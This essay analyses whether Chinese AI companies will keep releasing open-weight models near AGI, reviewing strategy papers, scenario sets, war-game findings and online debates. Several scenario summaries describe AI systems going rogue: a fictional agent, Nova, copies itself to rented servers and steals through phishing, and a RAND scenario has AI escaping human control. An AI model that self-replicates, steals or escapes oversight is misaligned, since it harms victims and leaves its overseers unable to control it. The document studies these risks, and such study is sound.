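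Continued Chinese releases would weaken Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*. Guarding an American model doesn't keep its abilities from North Korea for long if a Chinese company publishes something similar months later. But the releases would not remove his main fear, the theft of an automated AI researcher, because a few months' lead is worth much more once AI does most of the research. Releases also fit his belief that Beijing had not yet recognized how important AI would be, since a government that saw models as decisive weapons would be unlikely to let companies give them away.

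*Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* raises a different objection, that Aschenbrenner's case for speed doesn't depend on China understanding AI. If China is clueless, the essay argues, there is no reason to delay a technology with such large benefits. His advice to race would then be the same whatever China did, so evidence about Chinese releases could hardly change it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to his framing of the problem. Drawing on securitisation theory, which studies how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security, it places his essay among the national-security narratives that have kept great powers from dealing with threats to everyone. It also faults him for neglecting the option of a pause and being too pessimistic about cooperation.

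Aschenbrenner bases that pessimism on how much a country could gain by cheating. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly breaks a treaty could win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. The disagreement depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret project in time. Plan A in AI 2040 tries to solve that problem by making companies publish their research.

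### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its paper on 14 May 2026. President Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating chip exports, as The Decoder points out in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The company expects "transformative AI", which it compares to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to exist by 2028. The paper describes two situations the United States could be in by then.

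| | Commanding American lead | China near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag in 2028 | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| China's access to American chips | Enforcement increasingly blocks smuggling and the use of data centres abroad | Both continue, and Washington also allows more sales |
| Chinese AI abroad | Competes only in a small group of autocracies | Spreads rapidly because it is cheap and good enough |
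| Military balance | American AI deters attack | Chinese hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries |
| Chinese open-weight releases | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The two scenarios differ in three American policies, the first of which is chip controls. US law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies can rent them in Southeast Asia. Anthropic wants Congress to close this gap, pay for better enforcement against smugglers and restrict chipmaking equipment further. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls tighten, according to another estimate.

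This contradicts Aschenbrenner, who thought that China's 7-nanometre chips would be good enough and that it might make plenty of them. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute also becomes a lead in algorithms, because researchers need chips for experiments. By Cotra's formula, a laboratory with as much AI labour as its rival but one eleventh of the experiment compute would make discoveries at

1/√11 ≈ 30%

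of the rival's speed. National totals are only a rough guide, though, since a country can concentrate its chips in one laboratory.

Action against distillation matters because a trailing company that trains on the outputs of American models can benefit from experiments it couldn't run itself. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. It wants a law making clear that the practice is illegal, and it wants American companies and the government to be able to share information more easily. Chip controls would also help, since distilling a model effectively takes a certain amount of compute.

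Faster adoption of American AI abroad would affect market share more than model capability. In the second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the world, especially in poorer countries, and host models that are weaker but cheaper than American ones. Anthropic wants the US government to promote American chips and models before other countries come to depend on Chinese ones.

Anthropic's 2028 scenarios leave China's choices largely unexplained. The paper refers to several Chinese companies and treats them all as under the Party's control, but it doesn't forecast a merger between them or say who decides what they release. It attributes their ability to talented staff, American chips and distillation. It doesn't describe any theft of weights, although Anthropic would be an obvious target. Washington's choices determine which scenario comes about, and no event in either one changes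 China's release policy.

### Chinese open weights in Anthropic's argument

The paper does discuss open-weight models in its account of the present. Anthropic warns that anyone can remove the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks or to help build biological weapons. It also notes that businesses use Chinese open models less than closed ones, and that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If that trend continued to 2028, the scenarios would have little to cover on open weights, but Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for leaving them out.

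The second scenario comes closest to including open-weight releases when it attributes Beijing's success abroad partly to "on-prem flexibility", meaning that customers can run a model on their own machines. Open weights would allow this, but so would a private licence.

The omission matters because even the commanding American lead only delays dangerous releases. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack by itself. Chinese companies would reach that level in about April 2027 with a 12-month lag, or April 2028 with a 24-month lag. Nothing in the first scenario would stop them from publishing the weights. But the delay would give software makers time to fix vulnerabilities. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and others could do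 the same.

If Chinese companies keep releasing their models, Anthropic's arguments about misuse and foreign markets become stronger, but its argument about Chinese military dominance becomes weaker, because the Pentagon can download the models too. In late July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic said in a statement that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States, and that whether the weights are open is "irrelevant" to that concern. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

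Amodei is right that an army can use a model whether or not the public has it. But publishing the model also gives it to the army's rivals, which affects how long the army keeps its advantage. By his own reasoning, the shift towards proprietary models should worry Anthropic more than it seemed to in May, when the paper cited the shift as another sign that Chinese open models were doing poorly.

On misuse, his second concern, he does consider open weights riskier than closed ones. Anthropic had made this point more forcefully in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, warning that the risk "multiplies" if companies publish distilled models. Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban, since criminals would ignore it. He prefers mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that these would work only if Beijing took part. The tests replace the promotion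 of American exports in his July list of three measures, so the list favours Anthropic's sales less and depends more on China's agreement.

### Anthropic's interests and its critics

The three policies in the May paper would all help Anthropic commercially, by holding back its Chinese competitors or bringing it more customers. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Axios reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei agrees that a ban would do this but says he has never asked for one. He would exempt less capable models from mandatory tests, but he doesn't address the milder worry that large companies could afford the tests more easily.

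Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims but doesn't justify rejecting them. Executives at Chinese AI companies have the opposite interest, but they also name the shortage of compute as a main constraint, which supports Anthropic's claim about chips.

The claim about distillation is more contested. In *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that it is important to stop Chinese companies from hacking American services, but he objects to the term "distillation attacks" because researchers everywhere use distillation for legitimate work. According to a reader's comment on his site, Interconnects, Lambert thinks distillation has helped Chinese companies unevenly and restricting chips would matter more. The reader adds that American companies' terms of service bar everyone, not just China, from distilling a competing model. LawAI notes that the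 White House has also defended legitimate distillation, which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called a "vital part" of creating open models.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has published the most detailed criticism of the paper. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven of its assumptions. Ding first notes that the predicted date for transformative AI keeps moving. In January 2025, Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027. Ding also doubts that armies and economies can absorb the technology within weeks, the pace Anthropic suggests for some military uses. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate even though China has strong cloud companies. A Chinese model as good as the American ones would therefore not by itself make China as powerful as the United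 States.

One reader replied that Ding doesn't take seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. This objection is reasonable for research laboratories, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, and METR's October assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Ding's historical evidence applies better to the rest of the economy, so it weakens Anthropic's claims about military and commercial adoption more than its claim that compute will determine who has the best model.

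Ding also questions dividing the world into American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American company, has offered its users Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. This objection to the second scenario is stronger than Ding makes it. Anthropic fears that countries using Chinese AI will come under Beijing's influence, but a customer who holds the weights can retrain the model and keep using it without permission. Beijing would have more influence over customers who relied on an API or on Huawei's data centres.

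Chinese state media have focused on Anthropic's motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) calls the May paper ill-timed and criticizes it for not advocating dialogue. The second criticism is only partly fair, since Anthropic supports talks on AI safety but thinks they will go best when the United States has a large lead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will make such cooperation harder.

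In September, Amodei published an essay that called for slower AI development. According to a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the essay also called for working with China to gain time. The adviser thinks Amodei's description of China as a "grave danger" makes Chinese cooperation unlikely. An expert quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called such language "hostile" and "groundless".

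Some people who build Chinese models distrust Anthropic as well, which gives them a reason to publish their models that is missing from both strategy papers. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for themselves. He wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide them. One researcher doesn't set DeepSeek's policy, but if its leaders agree with him, American efforts to secure a lasting lead could make them more eager to publish.

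## Scenario sets and role-playing exercises in which China's path varies

A single scenario can't show whether China withholds its models because AGI is near or because of another of the scenario's assumptions. A set of scenarios is more useful because it shows how events change under different assumptions. In role-playing exercises, participants make China's decisions as events develop.

### Open and closed Chinas in five European scenarios

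*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures with two endings each. The researchers consulted experts, listed the main uncertainties and combined different answers into stories. The stories differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the study, presents them in its overview, *The future of AI*, as varied starting points for testing policies. The number of stories in which China closes its models is therefore not an estimate of how likely that is.

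In The Plateau, developers run short of good training data, and by 2027 officials in both countries doubt that AI will give either country a decisive military edge. Some companies publish older or smaller models, which people adapt to local languages. In the calmer ending, open models keep AI cheap, but Özcan and colleagues don't say whether any of those models are Chinese.

In the other ending, a fictional American company, OmniAI, publishes a capable agent in late 2027 with safeguards against harmful retraining. A research collective breaks the safeguards within months, and criminals use the altered model for a wave of cyberattacks. In response to the attacks, the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of any model that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train, so China stops releasing its strongest models. The ban also covers models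 well below the frontier, since the largest public models of mid-2026 in this story used well over ten times that much computation.

In Diplomacy, China restricts releases by agreement with the United States. An American AI agent, Nova, copies itself to rented servers in 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly by phishing and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. In early 2029 another American company warns that it can't make its newest model safe enough for the public. The two presidents agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, and to ban open models trained with more than 10^27 operations. Both countries continue their internal research.

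The two governments limit releases partly because each can check whether the other is complying, while a secret training run is much harder to detect. But the agreement keeps outside researchers away from the most dangerous systems. In one ending, foreign safety institutes can test only older or weaker models, and officials in both countries hesitate to share weights even with a few trusted scientists.

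Big AI covers Chinese releases in less detail. Three American companies end up with about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, while Chinese companies, short of chips, mainly serve customers at home. Training runs that take weeks in the United States take months in China. Beijing invests heavily but doesn't start an arms race, because AI agents aren't yet decisive in war. Liability and investor pressure lead developers to keep their best systems closed, but Özcan and colleagues don't say whether this includes Chinese developers.

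Arms Race is the most similar to AI 2027. In 2026 the American President starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies. China soon discovers the project. On its president's orders, the Chinese companies form a consortium with the government, pool their chips and stop publishing weights. They plan a research zone near the Three Gorges Dam. Chinese intelligence waits for better American models and then steals several in early 2027 with an insider's help.

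By June China has caught up. It uses the stolen models to speed up the training of its own, but keeps them out of military operations in case someone has tampered with their training data. American researchers later pull ahead again.

Özcan and colleagues published this story three months after AI 2027 appeared, and the two share many details, including the delayed theft and the research zone beside a power station. The story is therefore weak independent support for AI 2027. But it states that Chinese companies stop publishing, which AI 2027 never states, and it names the event that leads them to stop.

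In Take-off, the leading Chinese company, UnboundAI, keeps publishing models as AI research becomes almost fully automated, but it reveals less about its data and infrastructure. Beijing backs UnboundAI instead of merging it into a state project. The Chinese president arranges a partnership with a large technology company that gives UnboundAI five times as much compute, and by mid-2026 only the top three American companies are ahead of UnboundAI.

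China gains influence from this policy. European governments give up on building a European champion, partly because they can use Chinese open models. They also apply gentler rules to open models than to closed American ones. American officials worry that China will become the world's default supplier, so they approve an open release by FrontierAI, the leading American developer. UnboundAI responds two days later with its own set of models.

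FrontierAI can afford the release because the model it publishes is already five months out of date. Earlier that year, AI agents had tripled the pace of research at both companies. At that speed, five months of secret work is worth

5 × 3 = 15 months

at the old pace. A company can thus publish a strong model and still keep a large lead.

UnboundAI makes its hardest decision in early 2029, two months after FrontierAI begins selling access to a superintelligent system. It has three superintelligent models of its own, called Sage. After weeks of debate, it publishes the weights of the two smaller ones and offers the largest only through APIs and controlled business applications. Its managers know the dangers but fear that American companies will otherwise gain too much power. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, gives a similar reason for wanting open models.

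Terrorists later use an altered copy of the middle-sized Sage to help design a virus, and a few people die. Governments tighten controls on biology laboratories and expand disease monitoring, but Özcan and colleagues describe no new limits on open weights. They don't explain why the response differs from The Plateau, where cyberattacks were enough to bring about a ban.

In both Arms Race and Take-off, China is short of chips, its leaders work closely with AI companies, and the best American models are secret. The scenarios differ mainly in what the two governments think AI is for. In Arms Race they treat it as the key to military superiority, while in Take-off the Chinese leadership expects influence to come from industrial dominance. China's decision to close its models therefore follows from a belief about AI's military value rather than from the shared conditions. The approach of AGI may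 encourage that belief but doesn't guarantee it.

In the open path, UnboundAI consults European policymakers before publishing Sage, but Özcan and colleagues don't say whether Beijing approves. This is a weakness, because it is hard to believe that the Chinese government would have no say over a superintelligent model from a company it had helped to build, especially when the American military could also download the weights.

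### What RAND's eight futures imply for China

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the outcomes with the largest effects, not the most likely ones.

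The eight scenarios cover every combination of answers to two questions. The first is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development.

| Scenario | Development | What happens to China |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | Builds AGI, but allied limits on chips and other inputs keep it from making full use of it |
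| Cold War 2 | Several actors | Roughly matches the United States, and tries to make other countries dependent on Chinese AGI |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Loses power, as does the United States, because many groups gain AGI |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Signs a treaty limiting AGI after an accident, but secretly continues work |
| The New '90s | One actor | Falls more than a year behind an American effort under government control |
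| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | Leads in putting AGI to use, and offers partners surveillance technology and shared compute |
| The AGI Coup | One actor | Has no separate role in the story, in which AI systems escape human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | Fears falling behind for good, and may threaten or use force over Taiwan |

RAND's idea of centralisation concerns the number of leading developers in the world, whereas the merger in AI 2027 concerns the number of Chinese companies. Even in Authoritarian Advantage, China's AGI could come from a state project, one favoured company or several companies under close supervision.

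None of the eight scenarios describes a Chinese decision to publish or withhold a model. Only The Wild Frontier mentions the release of powerful models, as one of three ways AGI might spread, along with stolen weights and unexpectedly cheap development. It doesn't say who releases them. This is surprising because Pavel and colleagues expect models to spread if their owners want them to. One Chinese company could turn Cold War 2 into something like The Wild Frontier by publishing its best weights.

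In The Wild Frontier, companies, criminals and political radicals gain abilities that governments struggle to control. Beijing would have reason to prevent that even without a race. Because it values control at home, it might restrict open models whether it was ahead of the United States or behind.

There is still little research on such questions. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the American think tank CNAS, found that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had been studied less rigorously than the technology's likely path and implications.

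### How players of China behave in Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises do not script China's choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had as many as 60. The sessions lasted about four and a half hours each, or almost 200 hours in total.

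The standard game has four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among technologies. It may keep its choices secret. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides the results, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game, "radically transformative AI", is roughly equivalent to AGI.

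The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as a single team. Their players spent most turns planning at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. Formal nationalisation often came only late in the game. American companies also cooperated with their government, but were much more likely to act without its knowledge.

Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. China's players might hack an American company or bribe its Chinese employees. American teams also attacked Chinese projects. Thefts mattered most when one side led in research and the other in hacking, because a successful attack on the final turn could erase the research lead.

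Players representing China also tended to take safety seriously. They were at least as careful as those representing the American government and generally more consistent, since American policy could change after an election. They put research effort into safety and discussed it with American companies. But teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories.

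Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no game in which China's players published a model's weights, or considered doing so and refused. They do warn that a powerful developer could increase risk by open-sourcing advanced technology, and they list the rise of companies that promote open models, such as Meta and Mistral, among the developments that are hard to represent in their game.

### How the rules and the players shape the results

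The game's rules may explain the lack of Chinese releases. In Take-off, UnboundAI publishes two days after an American company and later two months after another American launch. The game's two-year turns are too long to show such a sequence. Players also have only two policy actions per turn, and they win partly by building up military, cyber and "soft" power. Publishing a model might earn some soft power, but the game has no teams of foreign customers or independent programmers for a Chinese company to win over, so it leaves out much of the commercial reason to publish, while secrecy is a standard option.

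The rules also make it easier for China to nationalise companies than for the United States. When the American government tries to take over a company, the facilitator may require an extra test for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The designers had good reasons for this difference, but it means that frequent nationalisation in the game partly reflects their own assumption.

The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. Twenty-one sessions were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight took place entirely online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players felt less comfortable playing China than a Western country, but they doubt that feeling confident made anyone's portrayal more accurate. All the sessions took place before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so players had less reason to think of China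 as a publisher of leading models.

The three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper, filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Their findings are mostly shared impressions ("often", "usually") rather than counts. The exercises behind AI 2027 have the same weakness.

The most believable results are those that go against what the players wanted. Many participants worked on AI risks or were training to, so it isn't surprising that they played a careful China. But no team about to deploy the most advanced AI ever chose to delay for safety reasons, although the facilitator almost always offered the chance. If even these players wouldn't wait, competition probably puts strong pressure on developers. That pressure doesn't necessarily favour secrecy, since competition is also why UnboundAI publishes Sage.

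*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises gave the American government different advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Those who expected a large advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Chinese leaders with the same expectation would have a strong reason to stop their companies from publishing.

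## The objection that scenarios leave out open-weight models, and the replies

Takeoff scenarios rarely mention models that anyone can download, and critics complained about this within months of *AI 2027*'s publication. Andrew Dickson argues in his 2025 LessWrong post that no account of the next few years is realistic without them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models, so the argument is largely about what those companies will do, though neither writer discusses Chinese policy at length.

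### What Dickson says is missing

Dickson names *Situational Awareness*, AI 2027 and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a story by a LessWrong user called joshc. In all of them, nearly every large effect of AI comes from closed models that one or two companies and governments control. He counts one use of "open source" in AI 2027 and none in joshc's story, but he overlooks the unnamed open-weight model that appears in AI 2027 in early 2026. He would accept a story in which open models disappear if the author explained why companies stop publishing or how governments enforce a ban. He doesn't call for regulation of today's open models.

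If model weights were public, people could misuse a model in biology before any superintelligence existed to stop them. Control over models would also extend beyond the decision-makers in AI 2027, most of whom want to avoid violence and preserve the international order. North Korea might not share those aims, and some users would deliberately let an AI agent run without supervision. Slowing AI development could make matters worse, because the world would wait longer for AI strong enough to defend it.

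Dickson's best example comes from the slowdown ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 can produce plans for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. If open models lag by a year, anyone could get similar plans from them in February 2029. The scenario runs to 2030 without mentioning this possibility.

Some of the plot would change as well. China would gain much less from stealing Agent-2 if a public model were nearly as good. OpenBrain's committee could shut down Agent-4 on the company's servers, but it couldn't shut down a similar model that thousands of people had downloaded.

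### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo concedes part of the criticism, saying the team thought about open models only a little and had very limited space. Dickson is right that the scenario should have explained why it left open models out, since readers can't check a forecast that the authors omitted.

For the years up to 2027, Kokotajlo has the better argument. He thinks open models won't be good enough to make a "super virus" on their own, and that few groups want one. He would worry much more if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that wanted to make one and lacked only the expertise a model could provide. Dickson gives no such list. His follow-up post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), cites a study that found language models "on the cusp" of helping novices to develop biological weapons, but this doesn't show how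 many people would use that help. Another commenter pointed out that a model that could hack and copy itself would also cause trouble.

The disagreement about 2028 and after is harder to settle. Kokotajlo thinks a minor laboratory might publish a model as good as the one from February 2027 in 2028, though he is far from certain of this. By then, he argues, an "army of superintelligences" would be working for the economy and the military. It would probably find terrorists before they finished a weapon, and could limit the damage if they succeeded.

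Dickson answers that this defence requires worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, backed by military force, by about 2028. AI 2027 describes no such system, and he doubts that one country could impose it on the others, however capable its AI. He notes that early forms of the biological risk had arrived by February 2026, but the superintelligences had not. Dickson thinks Kokotajlo's defence might work in a very fast takeoff, but is too important to leave out of the story. He says that in the race ending the Americans would realistically launch first strikes on terrorist groups and rival companies that posed a real threat, though he expects that few or none would pose one. If one of those companies were Chinese, the strike could start a war.

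The most important reply argues that a one-year lag is already long in AI, and during an intelligence explosion is "so long that it means irrelevance". The commenter is almost certainly Kokotajlo, because Dickson responds by asking why this doesn't appear in "your scenario". Dickson also asks for a survey or paper that supports the claim. The commenter refers him to AI 2027's own takeoff research and says a survey would be of little use, since hardly anyone has thought seriously about takeoff speeds.

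Scott Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that open models will be too weak to act as a check on superintelligence. The best open models are one or two years behind the leading companies, and the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two, so when the leaders pass human level, open models are only somewhat better than the models of 2025.

The argument depends on how far open models lag behind the leading ones, compared with the length of the takeoff. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. If open models stayed a fixed twelve months behind, the public would in December have a model from just before Agent-2. A six-month lag would give the public Agent-3, which multiplies research speed by ten, and a three-month lag would give it Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Dickson put the real lag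 at 6 to 12 months in early 2026, so the argument's premise had already weakened.

A fixed lag is a generous assumption for followers, however, because a follower without its own research model falls further behind as the leader accelerates. This supports Kokotajlo unless the open models are good at research, in which case each release speeds up the followers too. One commenter thought this was the main way open models could matter to superintelligence, because people running a large group of AI researchers need the weights if the group is to modify itself.

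A long lag makes an open model irrelevant for some purposes but not others. A country that wants military superiority cares how its AI compares with its rival's, and a model that is a year behind may be useless for that. Someone who wants to make a virus needs only a model that is good enough, and the same model will still be good enough a year later unless defences have improved. Kokotajlo therefore has the stronger argument about the race between countries, and Dickson has the stronger one about misuse. A slowdown strengthens Dickson's position on both, because the leader gives up the fast progress that makes a one-year lag so significant.

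Another commenter, who had tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, thought a single published paper might eliminate the lead. Retraining a small open model to reason had cost about $4,500 and made it competitive with far larger systems in high-school mathematics. If the next big advance were as cheap, a paper describing it might show everyone how to turn a medium-sized model into a weak AGI. Asked nine months later, the commenter couldn't say whether the prediction was holding up, because companies don't reveal how they improve their models.

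Alexander comes closest to the explanation Dickson wanted. He expects AI-enabled hacking to frighten people before AI-enabled biological weapons do, and he expects companies "like Meta and DeepSeek" to come under pressure to stop releases until they can prevent such misuse. This would give a Chinese company a reason to close its models even without a merger or a theft. But Alexander doesn't say who would pressure DeepSeek. The US government can't simply order it to stop releasing models, and the Chinese government might not want to.

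### Why a trailing developer publishes

Dickson expects companies to keep publishing their models, while Kokotajlo doubts that they would publish one as dangerous as Agent-2. Both positions depend on what a developer gains from a release.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian research institution Takshashila, quotes a March 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had not yet published its Kimi models, and Yang thought it would probably be irrational to publish a leading model. Laggards might publish theirs to stir up the market, he said, because a model that is behind has little value if its owner keeps it closed. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang called the release partly a matter of belief and partly a market strategy. He said that a release didn't improve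 the underlying model but did bring in customers. A start-up could, for example, train K2 into a specialised legal agent.

Publishing weights also lets other companies run the developer's model on their computers. A commentator named Chan told Scientific American that this "unlocks" the capacity hosting companies have already built, and he expected American platforms such as Databricks to offer Moonshot's Kimi K3. A Chinese company can therefore reach foreign customers without using its own scarce chips, although the hosts collect much of the money.

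Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of chips is the main motive for publishing models. Serving a popular model can take ten to a hundred times as many chips as training it, but older chips can do much of the serving, and some Chinese cloud companies have had more of them than they could use. Alibaba has the most computing capacity in China and publishes the most models, while smaller companies have often tried to charge for access first. But Alibaba also rents out computers and earns money when customers run its free models on them, which weakens the comparison. A start-up without a cloud business might still publish because it lacks the chips to serve everyone.

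Reputation is another reason to release models openly. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has called open source more of a cultural practice than a commercial one and said that contributing to it earns respect. That respect presumably helps a company recruit engineers. Chinese developers also learn from one another's releases, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee compares to a study group.

The trailing developer loses little by releasing its model's weights, because the leader already has a better model and customers who want the best one would have gone to the leader anyway.

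### What could reverse the choice

By Yang's reasoning, a company would stop publishing its models once it caught up with the leader. A company with the best model can charge for it, and publishing it would give that advantage to competitors. A company that is still behind could also stop publishing if it ran short of money. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. Investors may want a return on that, especially once weaker competitors have gone out of business and the price war has eased.

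Even a company with plenty of money may have less reason to release a model that speeds up research. Alexander expects companies to release few models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use their resources to go faster. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* likewise argues that growth in users would then be worth less to them. A commenter there is sceptical, expecting strong competition and cheap models that can do much of the work of expensive ones. If the commenter is right, a company would gain little by keeping a slightly better model secret, and would still have the usual reasons to publish.

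Dangerous abilities are a separate reason to withhold a model, because they can make a release unacceptable even when it costs the developer nothing. For example, a company might publish a weak coding model but withhold an equally profitable one that was good at hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that existing rules are not equipped to handle the risks of models that nobody can recall after release.

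Beijing could also impose secrecy on a company that wanted to publish its research models, if it saw them as military assets. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) describes openness as good for both the industry and the government so far, but suggests that limits may now be necessary.

### Which motives would survive near AGI

Kotasthane and colleagues give five explanations for Chinese openness and argue that this openness is durable because it would continue even if any one of them stopped applying. But they wrote about the market of 2026, and several of the explanations could weaken at the same time near AGI.

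| Explanation | How it favours release in 2026 | Near AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Low training costs | Distillation and efficient designs make a model cheaper to give away | Weakens: leaders that keep their best models in-house leave nothing to distil |
| National prestige | A strong public model shows that China can compete | Survives, but an older model or API access may be enough |
| Damage to American companies' revenue | Free models push down the price of API access | Survives while those companies depend on sales |
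| Ability to absorb losses | State support and cheap capital sustain a price war | Survives, but a government that pays can also demand secrecy |
| Demand for Chinese infrastructure | Free models bring customers to Chinese clouds, hardware and energy equipment | Survives for ordinary models, though research competes for the same chips |

Prestige and infrastructure look like the most durable reasons to release open-weight models, because neither requires a company to publish its best model. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the year to September 2025, partly because developers used its free Qwen models. Those customers need a model that does their work well, and it may be much weaker than Alibaba's best.

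China's motive to damage American companies' revenue might even grow stronger for a while, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their next models with income from customers. It would fade if the American government began to fund these companies, or if investors cared more about their secret research systems than their sales.

Kotasthane and colleagues do expect limits on open-weight releases, probably from late 2028, once three conditions hold. The industry must shrink to perhaps five to eight large companies, because Beijing can't coordinate hundreds. Foreign customers must depend on Chinese clouds enough to stay when free releases stop. And American companies must have lost much of their pricing power, with developers elsewhere keeping prices down, so that further Chinese releases would achieve little. The industry was already consolidating in August 2026, but Kotasthane and colleagues find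 the other two conditions unmet.

The paper also considers how quickly others could replace the missing Chinese models. If replacing them took a few months, China would lose customers and gain no leverage, but if it took 12 to 18 months, Beijing could bargain with countries that had come to rely on its models. China never restricted exports of solar panels despite dominating the market, because it profited from selling them everywhere.

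This forecast is about trade, and none of its three conditions concerns automated research. Kotasthane and colleagues mention national security only as one of the pressures on Beijing to restrict exports. If a model greatly sped up research, Beijing could act before foreign customers were locked in, because it would be weighing lost cloud revenue against a military advantage. The late-2028 date is therefore most useful if AI progress stays fairly gradual.

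### A worked choice: a model that doubles research speed

In a hypothetical case with assumed numbers, a Chinese developer is four months of ordinary research behind the American leader. The developer has a new model that doubles its pace of algorithmic progress. The leader has a secret model that triples the leader's pace, which is close to Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. All other Chinese and American laboratories use weaker models that multiply their pace by 1.5.

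The comparison covers six months in which nobody gets a better model. Every laboratory has enough chips to use the new one. If the developer publishes, outside companies serve the customers. If it sells access, serving them takes chips away from research and reduces its own multiplier to 1.8, while other laboratories buy enough access to raise theirs to 1.75. Progress is the multiplier times six months:

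| | Publish weights | Sell access | Keep in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's progress | 12 months | 10.8 months | 12 months |
| Progress of each other laboratory | 12 months | 10.5 months | 9 months |
| Developer's gain on those laboratories | 0 | 0.3 months | 3 months |
| American leader's progress | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Developer's final distance behind the leader | 10 months | 11.2 months | 10 months |

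Publishing doesn't hurt the developer's position against the leader. The developer gives up a three-month gain on everyone else for users and reputation, a trade that a start-up afraid of being forgotten might accept. Selling access is the slowest option for research, but it brings in money that could pay for more chips, and the developer can still cut off a customer. If the company is about to run out of money, the income may matter more than the lost month or so.

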